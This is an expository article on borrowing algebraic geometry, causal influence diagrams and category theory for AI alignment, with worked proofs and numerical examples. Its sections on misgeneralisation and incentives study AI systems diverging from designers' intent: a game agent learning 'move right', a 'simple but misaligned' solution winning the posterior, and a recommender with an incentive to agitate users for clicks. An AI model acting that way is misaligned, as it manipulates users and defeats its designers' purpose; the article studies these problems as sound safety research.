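# Importing established mathematics into AI alignment research

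## What it means to borrow mathematics for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems work "without deviating from the designer's intention", a common short definition given in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024). Engineers choose a modern system's architecture, its training data and a score to optimise, and a training procedure produces the rest. Because no one writes the system's behaviour line by line, it can differ from what the designers intended without anyone noticing. Some researchers hope to work out mathematically when that will happen, and a number of them use existing mathematics from older fields. They mainly borrow algebraic geometry (the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define), causal graphs, and category theory (a general language for structures and the maps between them).

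The alternative to borrowing is to build new mathematics for alignment. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, opens by claiming that safe AI needs new mathematics, then organizes its chapters by existing field. These choices are more compatible than they seem, because borrowing comes in degrees. *Agent Incentives* (2021), for example, takes causal graphs from statistics and proves results about four concepts defined on them, two old and two new.

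Researchers who borrow a mature theory get checked proofs, textbooks and people who know how to use it. They also get assumptions chosen for a different problem, and specialists who would like the theory to be relevant. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, works on bringing algebraic geometry into alignment through singular learning theory. In a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he acknowledged that a year earlier it was fair to doubt whether the theory was more than a "nerd-snipe", a puzzle that absorbs clever people whether or not it is useful.

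### Which solution training finds

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model fits the data.

Training returns one setting of a model's parameters, whereas Bayesian learning returns a probability distribution over all possible settings. Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter, w, the chance of heads, which can be only 0.5 or 0.8, and ten tosses give eight heads. The loss is the average, over the tosses, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each result. It is 0.69 at w = 0.5 and 0.50 at w = 0.8, so training picks 0.8. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, which is a probability for each value of w before any toss. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that value gave the data, then rescales the results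 to add up to one. If the prior is one half for each value, the rescaled distribution, called the posterior, puts 87% on 0.8 and 13% on 0.5. Much of the dispute over importing algebraic geometry is about how far a theory of the posterior can substitute for a theory of training.

Unlike in the coin model, different parameters in a neural network often give the same predictions. A minimal example is a line through the origin, y = abx, whose slope is the product of two parameters. Setting a = 2 and b = 3 gives the same line as a = 1 and b = 6. If the true slope is zero, the best settings are all those with ab = 0, which form the two axes of the (a, b) plane. Statisticians call such a model singular. Their standard theorems assume that the best setting is a single point and that the loss rises around it like a bowl. Here the best settings form a cross instead, and algebraic geometers study crosses,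 cusps and similar shapes.

A good fit to the training data is not enough for safety. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. Many functions therefore agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, and the designer cares which one training has found. Levine's example is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level during training, and the agent learned to move right, which looked like success until the coin was placed somewhere else.

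### What an agent is motivated to do

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. In a causal graph, each point is a variable and the arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention replaces the usual mechanism behind one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not. We cannot distinguish the two cases from records of smoke and fire alone, which is why Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) insist in *Causal Inference* that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, any suitably exogenous causal process, roughly one that comes from outside the system, can intervene, whether or not a person is involved.

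A causal influence diagram (CID) is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node. An agent controls the decision nodes, and the values of the utility nodes make up its score. For example, a content recommender might be scored on the time users spend on the platform. Its diagram could have an arrow from the recommended item to the user's mood, and another from the mood to the time spent. Because mood affects the score, a recommender that maximises its score may gain by making people anxious, though nobody asked it to. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) introduced these diagrams and aimed to use the graph to identify systematically what an agent would gain by learning about and what it would gain by influencing.

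### How a coarse description relates to a detailed one

The detailed description of a network is a very long list of numbers, and any account of it in terms of concepts or goals is a coarse description. Category theory offers a precise way to state when the coarse description is faithful to the detailed one.

*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) gives the textbook definitions. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z compose into an arrow from X to Z, and grouping a longer chain differently does not change the result. Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow composed with it unchanged. A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another, preserving identities and composition. A diagram commutes if all paths between the same two objects compose to the same arrow.

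A house has two rooms and one heating dial, and turning the dial by t degrees warms both rooms by t degrees. The turns form a category with a single object, with addition as composition and the zero turn as the identity. One functor sends each turn to its effect on the pair of room temperatures, and another sends it to its effect on the average temperature. In the square relating these effects, the top edge warms both rooms by t, the two sides take the average, and the bottom edge adds t to the average. The square commutes because warming and then averaging gives the same number as averaging and then adding t. This holds for every turn, so averaging is a natural transformation, a consistent family of arrows from the outputs of one functor to those of another (here the family has one member).

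If a stove then holds the first room at 25 degrees, the new average is (25 + the second room's temperature)/2. The old average does not determine the second room's temperature, so no map from the old average to the new one can make the square commute. The average is therefore a faithful summary under some interventions but not others. When intervening and coarsening give the same result in either order, the coarse causal model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. The house example can be understood without the concept of a functor.

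### Where the theories came from

This mathematics was developed outside AI safety. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, studied how efficiently a model such as a neural network learns when its best parameters form a set with singular points. He drew on pure mathematics, using Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities, a zeta function due to Gel'fand, and the polynomials of Bernstein and Sato. The causal tools combine influence diagrams with causal modelling. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date influence diagrams to the mid-1970s, when they replaced awkward work with decision trees. The diagrams had only a mild influence on research into automated reasoning, which Judea Pearl, in his retrospective *Influence Diagrams*, attributes to their lack of a formal underpinning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's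 *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in 1921, with Pearl's work among the major later influences. The 2019 paper on CIDs combined the two by giving every arrow in an influence diagram Pearl's causal interpretation.

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in 1945 as preparation for functors and natural transformations. According to nLab's *References on category theory*, their paper was first rejected for having no content. The 2006 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Theory* says they knew from the start that categories were dispensable in practice, but a later version omits this remark.

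### Three questions for every import

Do the theorem's assumptions hold for the system? Does the borrowed mathematics give a new proof or prediction? Would a simpler tool have been enough?

Levine states that Watanabe's theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the method used in practice to train networks by adjusting their parameters in small, noisy steps to reduce the loss. Murfet likewise told AXRP that expecting a training run to behave like the Bayesian posterior is a guess to be tested, and that no rigorous argument yet supports it. The imported causal methods have different limitations: *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that its criteria require known causal relationships, and that causal diagrams cope badly with relationships that change over time. The first limitation is less serious than it might be, since many of the causal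 relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective.

Some theorems assume an infinite supply of something, which no real system has. An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as a quantity, such as the number of data points, grows without bound. For example, the law of large numbers says that the fraction of heads in repeated coin tosses tends to the coin's true chance of heads. It implies nothing about the fraction after ten tosses, or even a billion. The finite-regime gap is the difference between what such a theorem guarantees and what is known for a finite system. For coins, Hoeffding's inequality closes this gap. It shows that the probability that the fraction of heads after n tosses differs from the true chance by 0.05 or more is at most 2e^(−n/200). This bound is about 0.013 for a thousand tosses, but for ten tosses it is about 1.9, which is useless because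 no probability exceeds 1.

Nobody has a bound this clean on the quantities that matter to alignment in neural networks. Watanabe himself remarks that even a huge sample in deep learning is far smaller than infinity. Similarly, Murfet says we don't know the lower-order terms, the parts of the formula that fade as the data grow, and that at realistic sizes they could outweigh the effect the formula predicts.

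Novelty is harder to judge, because translating a known fact into a new vocabulary can feel like discovering something. A fair test is whether the theory led anyone to look where they would not have looked otherwise. Murfet's group expected the posterior to jump between qualitatively different solutions as data accumulate, so they looked for something similar in training. They reported four or five distinct stages in language models of about three million parameters, most of them barely visible in the loss curve. This is some evidence that the theory contributed something new, but it is weaker than a deduction would be, because the step from the posterior to training is unproved. Murfet also grants that people outside his field had independently described learning in stages.

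Researchers who have learned a difficult tool can easily forget simpler ones. The learning coefficient, the central quantity in the import from algebraic geometry, measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed error decreases. Murfet explains that when the loss near its minimum is a sum of squares of k variables, the coefficient is k/2. In that case, one can use ordinary calculus to count the directions in which the loss curves upward, without Hironaka's resolution of singularities. In the line example with true slope zero, however, the loss is proportional to a²b². Every second derivative vanishes at the crossing point, where a = b = 0, so the count gives 0, while the correct coefficient is 1/2. The algebraic geometry is worth using only if trained networks sit at points like that crossing.

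### Four kinds of evidence

A proof establishes its conclusion for every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet, but it doesn't show whether a particular network meets them. Levine illustrates the difference with small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a finite group. Researchers who analyzed these networks found an algorithm that uses the group's irreducible representations, the basic ways of writing its elements as matrices. The algorithm is proven to give right answers, but researchers know that trained networks use it only from observation, and they still have to train a given network to find out which representations it will use. Published proofs can also be wrong. In July 2026 an AI model that Levine had set to audit a list of open problems found a gap in the proof of a 2019 theorem by Andrew Critch. An argument for cooperation between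 programs that read each other's code depends on that theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a machine-checked proof.

Exactly solvable models are simple enough that researchers can write down the whole course of learning. The standard example is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply by matrices. Under suitable conditions on the inputs and starting weights, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli split its training into separate equations, one for each pattern in the data. For two layers that start in balance, a pattern of strength s obeys τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), where a is how much of the pattern the network has learned and τ sets the time scale. If a starts small, it stays near zero for a while and then climbs quickly to s, and it climbs sooner for stronger patterns. If the climbs are far enough apart in time, the loss falls in steps. Researchers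 can use this model to see exactly why learning comes in stages, and to compare a limit formula with the exact result at finite size. But stacked linear layers still compute only a linear function, and extending such exact solutions to the nonlinear networks used in practice is an open problem.

Experiments can show that something happens in trained networks even when nobody can solve those networks mathematically, but how much they show depends on their design. A simple function of a network's internal values may predict some property of the input even if the network never uses that property. To establish use, Levine notes, the experimenter has to overwrite the internal value and check whether the behaviour changes. Findings from small networks also may not hold for larger ones. Murfet said in 2024 that it remained unclear whether his group's stages matter for very large models. Two years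 later, Levine still describes the work as mostly on relatively small networks with preliminary validation, although related methods have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a billion-parameter language model.

The record of a research programme, meaning what its members promised, what they delivered, and who funded and adopted it, is the weakest guide to whether its claims are true. Watanabe and his students worked on singular models for about twenty years while, by Murfet's account, hardly anyone outside their group studied the learning process they described. Eilenberg and Mac Lane's paper received a rejection, yet it founded a field that, according to nLab, has since spread into almost every area of mathematics. A busy record can just as easily reflect money and enthusiasm. Records are better evidence of whether people with no stake in a programme have used its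 tools in their own work.

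## Proofs from algebraic geometry about learning from data

The standard theorems of statistics are about regular models, whose loss has a single best parameter setting. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is nondegenerate there, so the loss curves upward in every direction. As data accumulate, a regular model's posterior approaches a normal distribution that narrows around the best setting.

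Neural networks are not regular. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. The best settings then form a line or a surface along which the loss is flat. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) lists mixtures, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines as further singular models, and remarks that a model built to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular. More data doesn't make the old theorems apply, because the posterior of a singular model need not approach a normal distribution.

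### The cost of not knowing the parameters

The free energy of a model is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, gives to the data (all logarithms here are natural). For the coin model with settings 0.5 and 0.8, the free energy after eight heads in ten tosses is 5.56. If we had known to use 0.8 from the start, it would have been 5.00, so our uncertainty about the setting added 0.56.

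When parameters vary continuously, this cost grows with the number of examples n. Let K(w) be the expected loss at w minus the lowest possible expected loss. The probability of n examples under w is typically about e^(−nK(w)) times their probability under the best setting. Settings with K(w) well above 1/n therefore add almost nothing to the average, while those with K(w) well below 1/n count nearly in full. So the average is roughly the best setting's probability times the prior volume of the region where K(w) ≤ 1/n, and the cost is roughly minus the logarithm of that volume.

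In a regular model with d parameters, K is close to a sum of d squares once we rescale the axes, so the region is a ball of radius proportional to 1/√n. Its volume is proportional to n^(−d/2), which gives a penalty of (d/2) log n plus a constant. For ten parameters, (d/2) log n is about 35 at a thousand examples and 69 at a million. Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC, 1978) adds (d/2) log n to the total loss of the best-fitting setting, and statisticians use the sum to choose between models.

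### Counting nearly optimal parameters

In a singular model the region where K is small is no longer a ball, so we have to work out how its volume shrinks. Let V(ε) be the prior volume of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n turns the cost into λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1. When λ is smaller, nearly optimal settings are more plentiful.

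Three small examples can be worked out completely. In each, every parameter ranges from −1 to 1 with a uniform prior, so prior volume is proportional to length or area.

For K = w², the values of w with K ≤ ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as in any regular model with one parameter.

For K = (u + v)², the condition is |u + v| ≤ √ε, which describes a diagonal strip across a square of area 4. Outside the strip are two right triangles with legs 2 − √ε and total area (2 − √ε)², so the strip has area 4√ε − ε. For small ε the √ε term dominates, so λ is again 1/2 and m is 1, although the model has two parameters. This model is singular, but analyzing it doesn't require algebraic geometry, because in the coordinates u + v and u − v the loss depends only on u + v.

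K = a²b² is, up to a constant factor, the loss of the line y = abx when the true slope is zero. (*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) records that λ stays the same if we replace the squared error in the slope with another function whose Hessian is positive definite at the truth.) The condition is now |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter of the square where a and b are positive, b can be anything up to 1 while a ≤ √ε, and anything up to √ε/a after that. The area of this region is √ε plus the integral of √ε/a from √ε to 1, or √ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The four quarters have a total area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

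| Loss K | Share of settings with K ≤ 0.0001 | λ | m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | 1.0% | 1/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1.0% | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |
| a² + b² (regular, for comparison) | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |

The crossing in a²b² changes only m. Elsewhere on the two axes, one factor is nearly constant and the loss looks like a single square, which already gives λ = 1/2. So far the new geometry has added only a log log term. It also comes with a nuisance, since *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) describes convergence in a toy model with m = 2 as logarithmically slow.

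### What resolving a singularity adds

Crossings can also change λ itself. In the artificial model y = ab(a + b)x, again with a true slope of zero, the loss is proportional to a²b²(a + b)², and the best settings form three lines that cross at the origin. Near any other point on these lines, the loss behaves like the square of a single variable, so λ is 1/2 there. At the origin, every second derivative is zero, so the Hessian can't be used to determine λ.

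Geometers handle such a point with a blow-up. They write a = s and b = st, so that t is the slope of the line from the origin to (a, b). The origin becomes the line s = 0, with a separate point for each direction, so the three lines no longer meet each other. The loss becomes s⁶t²(1 + t)², and a small area da db becomes |s| ds dt. Vertical directions have infinite slope, but exchanging a and b gives a second patch that covers them, with the same powers.

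Suppose the loss has a factor s^(2k) and the area element has a factor |s|^h. The condition s^(2k) ≤ ε means |s| ≤ ε^(1/2k), and integrating |s|^h over that range gives something proportional to ε^((h+1)/2k), so the factor's exponent is (h+1)/2k. For s, 2k = 6 and h = 1, so the exponent is 1/3. The factors t and 1 + t each have exponent 1/2. λ is the smallest exponent, since that gives the most volume, so λ = 1/3. m is the largest number of factors with that exponent that vanish at a single point, and only s has exponent 1/3, so m = 1. At ε = one millionth, ε^(1/3) is 0.01 and ε^(1/2) is 0.001, so most of the nearly optimal settings lie close to the crossing.

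Hironaka proved in 1964 that finitely many blow-ups turn any real analytic function (one that a convergent power series describes near each point) into a product of powers like the one above. The volume law therefore holds for every analytic model, including models whose λ nobody can calculate, and λ is always rational. Different sequences of blow-ups give the same λ and m. Statisticians also use an equivalent definition, in which −λ is the largest pole of the zeta function ∫K(w)^z φ(w) dw, where φ is the prior, as in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025). For K(w) = w², the integral of w^(2z) from −1 to 1 is 2/(2z + 1), which has a pole at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2.

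We can sometimes find λ for a particular model without the full machinery. Watanabe's 2012 paper uses four coordinate patches to show that a small neural network with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ has λ = 3/4, where half the parameter count would be 3/2. We can get the same value more simply by replacing c with c′ = ab + c, which leaves volumes unchanged and turns the loss into c′² + a²b⁴, whose two terms share no parameters. Watanabe's 2024 review lists two rules for losses built from separate sets of parameters: the coefficient of a sum is the sum of the coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smaller of the two. Since c′² and a² each have coefficient 1/2 and b⁴ has 1/4, the product a²b⁴ has coefficient 1/4, and λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

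The learning coefficient λ is rarely this easy to calculate for realistic networks. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, notes that mathematicians have exact values for particular singular models but no broadly applicable method. Deep linear networks are among the solved cases. For networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, proves an upper bound that covers smooth activation functions such as swish. If a network has one input, one output and three hidden swish units, and the true function is zero, the bound shows that λ is at most 1. A regular model with the same number of parameters, six, would have λ = 3.

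The same paper gives some evidence that singular points matter in networks and not only in invented examples. Kurumadani's earlier bound used only the smooth points of the set of best settings. In some cases it was far from the exact λ, which could be found only by looking at the singular points. But this evidence concerns where the coefficient is smallest, and a trained network may be somewhere else.

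### Watanabe's theorem and its assumptions

The volume argument above is only a sketch, because it ignores how K on a finite sample differs from its expected value. Watanabe's theorem supplies the proof, under these conditions:

- The n examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
- The parameter set is closed and bounded, and the prior is smooth and positive.
- The logarithm of the ratio between the best setting's probability and the model's probability is an analytic function of the parameters.
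- Near the best settings, the average square of that log ratio is at most a constant times its average.

If the model can also represent the truth exactly, the free energy is

F = nS + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R,

where S is the loss per example that the true distribution itself would have on the sample. The remainder R is random but stays bounded in probability as n grows. The expected generalisation error is λ/n, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. It measures the extra loss, on a fresh example from the same distribution, of predictions averaged over the posterior.

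The same λ appears in both formulas because the free energy is the sum of the losses from predicting each example using the ones before it. The expected excess loss on the next example is therefore about λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, or roughly λ/n. This is not a proof, since R can also change between n and n + 1. With a thousand examples, λ = 1 gives an expected excess loss of about 0.001, compared with 0.003 for a regular model with six parameters.

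Real systems don't meet all of these conditions. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a corner and so is not analytic, although many recent transformers use smooth variants. Successive words in a text are not independent. If the model can't represent the truth, the best setting's loss replaces S in the formula, and the generalisation error no longer falls to zero. The variance condition in the last bullet holds automatically when the model can represent the truth or is regular. Otherwise it can fail, and Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, shows that the learning curves can then follow a different law. The case where the model can't represent the truth is the relevant one for deep learning because, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) remark in *You Are What You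 Eat*, no one believes that an image classifier learns the exact distribution of its images.

The advantage of singular models also depends on the prior. If the prior is positive at the singularities, λ is less than d/2. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often choose as an objective default, is zero there, and Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2.

### How solutions compete for the posterior

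The expansion also holds for part of the parameter space. The free energy of a region around a local minimum with expected loss L and local coefficient λ is about nL + λ log n. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to e raised to minus its free energy.

If two solutions have the same loss and their coefficients are 3 and 3.5, the ratio of their shares grows like √n. At 10,000 examples it is about 100 to 1 in favour of the smaller coefficient, ignoring constant factors. This is why *Patterning* (2026) treats the local coefficient as the measure of complexity that determines which algorithm is favoured when losses are equal. A solution is "simple" in this sense if many nearby settings do almost equally well, whether or not it has fewer parameters or is easy for a person to follow.

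When the losses differ, the outcome depends on n. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 5, an accurate one has λ = 20, and the crude solution's expected loss is 0.01 higher per example. Apart from the loss they share, their free energies are 0.01n + 5 log n and 20 log n, respectively.

| Examples n | Crude solution | Accurate solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 44.5 | 138.2 |
| 10,000 | 146.1 | 184.2 |
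| 20,000 | 249.5 | 198.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,057.6 | 230.3 |

Lower is better, so the crude solution is favored at 10,000 examples but not at 20,000. The two are level at about 14,400 examples, where n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss (15/0.01 = 1,500). The crude solution's share of the posterior falls abruptly, from 99% to 1% over roughly a thousand examples. This is the Bayesian account of phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps between distant regions as data accumulate.

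A larger share of the posterior doesn't guarantee better predictions. By the generalisation formula, the crude solution's expected error is 0.01 + 5/n and the accurate one's is 20/n, which are equal at 1,500 examples. Between 1,500 and about 14,400 examples, most of the posterior is on the crude solution even though it predicts worse. At 5,000 examples, its expected error is 0.011, compared with 0.004 for the accurate one. Watanabe notes that, in general, the region with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation error. He adds that the jumps make it hard to diagnose whether learning has gone wrong.

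These figures use only the leading terms. The crude solution's lead peaks at about 95, at 1,500 examples. If the omitted terms favoured the accurate solution by more than that, the crude solution would never lead and there would be no transition. The theorem can't rule this out at any given n, though *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version of the theory for finite samples. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Chen and colleagues have verified the predicted transitions for Bayesian learning in small models.

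Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same calculation to alignment, calling the crude solution "simple but misaligned" and the accurate one "complex but aligned". On this reading, a designer could write training data for which the intended behaviour is the unique best solution and still get a simplified version, because the data are finite. The mathematics shows that this can happen to a Bayesian learner. But the claim that the aligned solution is more complex comes from a separate argument, that human values involve so many contingent rules and edge cases that a shortcut will usually be simpler. If the intended behaviour had the smaller λ, the same formula would favour it.

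### A replacement for BIC, and a way to estimate λ

The immediate gain for statisticians was a correction to BIC, whose penalty of (d/2) log n is too large for singular models. Drton and Plummer's sBIC replaces d/2 with an estimate of λ. This is difficult because λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown in practice.

Watanabe's 2012 paper avoids this problem by sampling. Watanabe multiplies the total loss by a number β between 0 and 1 before forming the posterior, so that β = 0 gives the prior and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. The free energy equals the average total loss under this tempered posterior, integrated over β from 0 to 1, so the average total loss equals the free energy at some intermediate β. Watanabe proved that this β approaches 1/log n. The average total loss at β = 1/log n therefore approximates the free energy, and he named this average the widely applicable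 Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

The same method gives an estimate of λ, because the tempered average exceeds the best setting's total loss by about λ/β. For example, when K = w², the average of nw² is 1/(2β), as expected for λ = 1/2. We can measure the average at two values of β and subtract to remove the unknown best loss, then solve for λ. This is an advance over resolving singularities by hand, and later work on trained networks builds on it. However, the guarantee is weak at finite n. In general, the error term in Watanabe's proof shrinks like 1/√(log n), multiplied by an unknown constant, and 1/√(log n) falls only from 0.27 at a million examples to 0.19 at a trillion.

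WBIC also tends to overestimate the evidence for Gaussian mixture models and can be sensitive to the prior, according to *Discussion of: "A Bayesian information criterion for singular models"* (2016), a comment on Drton and Plummer's paper. Where λ is available, sBIC can do better, as it did in an example of choosing the rank of a matrix.

### Gradient descent and unfamiliar data

Both of Watanabe's formulas are about the posterior, and they don't imply that gradient descent will end up in the region with the most posterior weight.

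Even if a learner were perfectly Bayesian, the theory would not guarantee its safety, because K(w) is an average over the training distribution and inputs that never occur there contribute nothing to it. In the video game where the coin was always at the right end during training, "move right" and "go to the coin" can both have K = 0. Which one the learner favours then depends only on λ and the lower-order terms, and Levine points out that nothing in the theory connects a small λ with the behaviour the designer intended. The generalisation formula doesn't help either, since it covers fresh examples from the same source, and a learner that had settled entirely on "move right" would satisfy it.

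Inspecting a singular model's parameters may not show whether it has learned what its designer meant, because, as Watanabe observes, a parameter's role in such a model is not uniquely determined. He warns that if we merge all parameter settings that give the same predictions, the resulting space generally has infinitely many dimensions around a singularity, so the parameters remain as hard to interpret as before.

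## Proofs from causal diagrams about incentives

The theorems about causal influence diagrams (CIDs) apply directly to finite systems, whereas Watanabe's formulas become exact only as the number of examples grows without bound. The CID theorems do assume that the diagram is correct, and most of them are about agents that choose optimally.

The CIDs in *Agent Incentives* have no cycles, and no arrows lead out of their utility nodes. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of the utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent observes that variable before deciding.

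A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds numbers to a CID, which has none. It gives every variable except the decisions a function that computes the variable's value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and an independent random input. The agent supplies the functions for the decisions by choosing a policy, a rule that turns observations into a decision. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. Once the agent has a policy, we can work out what would have happened if one variable had taken a different value and the random inputs had stayed the same.

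### Which observations can help

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. Fitness depends on the intake and on physical activity, which the system can't observe. It observes a step count, which activity affects, and a rough estimate of walking distance that a program calculates from the step count alone.

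Would either observation help? The tool for answering this is d-separation, which shows when one variable can't carry information about another, given what we already know. Information can flow along a path in the graph, with or against the arrows, unless some node blocks it:

- In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, B blocks the path if we know B.
- In a collider A → B ← C, B blocks the path unless we know B or something downstream of it. A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. They are independent, but if the alarm is ringing, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

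Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent given the observed variables, whatever the model's parameters are.

To test whether an observation can improve the decision, we treat the decision and the agent's other observations as known, and look for an open path from the observation to a utility node downstream of the decision. The step count has an open path to fitness through activity, because activity is unknown. The distance estimate has no open path, because the known step count or the known decision blocks each of its paths to fitness. The estimate therefore can't improve an optimal recommendation.

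### Four concepts and their criteria

If we delete every information link that fails this test, we get a trimmed graph, which some of the four criteria in *Agent Incentives* use. All four apply to graphs with a single decision.

| Concept | What it means for a variable X | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | The agent could get higher expected utility by observing X before deciding | With an information link from X added, X passes the test above |
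| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to X would change the decision | The trimmed graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The agent could get higher expected utility by also choosing how X behaves | The trimmed graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X alone took the value that some other decision would have given it | The graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

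Value of information applies only to variables that aren't downstream of the decision, since otherwise the added link would create a cycle.

A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their high school and gender. In the assumed graph, race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. Race has no value of information, because the program already has the school as an input, and knowing race as well would not improve the prediction. But race can have a response incentive, because it affects the prediction through the school. If race has a response incentive, every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that some applicants would get a different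 prediction if their race had been different.

If the university hides the school from the program, the results are reversed. Race can now have value of information, but it can't have a response incentive. A university that asked only whether the program would benefit from knowing race would approve the design that shows the school and worry about the one that hides it.

### Recommending posts

A variable can have value of control even if the agent can't influence it. For example, a content recommender would get more clicks if it could choose its users' original opinions, but it can't influence them because they were formed before it posted anything. The instrumental control incentive covers only variables that the agent can influence and that affect its utility.

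In this example with invented numbers, the recommender shows ten posts, either all neutral or all polarising. A calm user stays calm after seeing neutral posts and becomes agitated after seeing polarising ones. The user's clicks depend on both the posts and the user's state.

| | Neutral posts | Polarising posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm user | 4 clicks | 3 clicks |
| Agitated user | 5 clicks | 6 clicks |

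A calm user who sees neutral posts clicks four times. Polarising posts agitate the user, who then clicks six times, so the optimal policy is to polarise. To check for an instrumental control incentive, we keep the polarising posts but suppose the user stays calm, as they would have with neutral posts. The user would then click three times instead of six, so the system gains by changing the user's state and the incentive is present. Even without the numbers, the path posts → opinions → clicks shows that such an incentive is possible.

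*Agent Incentives* proposes changing the objective so that the system maximises the clicks predicted for each post by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the utility, so the path from posts to utility through those opinions is gone. In the example, the model predicts four clicks for neutral posts and three for polarising ones, so the system chooses neutral posts. The fix depends on the model predicting the clicks of a user whom the system hasn't yet influenced. One suggestion is to train the model on posts offered individually.

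Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), uses a variant in which the utility is the number of clicks the user would have made after seeing only inert posts. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, so estimating it takes further assumptions.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the user's opinions stay the same. If a calm user would click on five polarising posts instead of three, the redesigned system would choose polarising posts, and the user would become agitated as a side effect. Carey defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, to include such cases. A graph admits an impact incentive on X whenever X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, so the redesigned recommender's graph still admits one on the user's opinions.

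Designers could instead penalise the system for moving opinions away from some baseline. Opinions would then affect the utility again, which would bring back the instrumental control incentive, because the system would gain by keeping opinions near the baseline. Carey thinks this is appropriate when the designers want to prevent any drift, including drift caused by politically motivated content creators. If they worry only about manipulation by the system, he prefers to remove the path, which leaves users free to develop new interests.

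### What a missing path proves

A graphical criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no SCIM with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive, at least one SCIM with that graph has it. A sound and complete criterion is the best possible test that uses only the graph.

The soundness and completeness proofs for the instrumental control incentive are both short. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, then either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility. Giving X the value it would have had under another decision therefore leaves utility unchanged, which proves soundness. For completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, make each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so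 the only optimal choice is 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers utility from 1 to 0, so the incentive is present.

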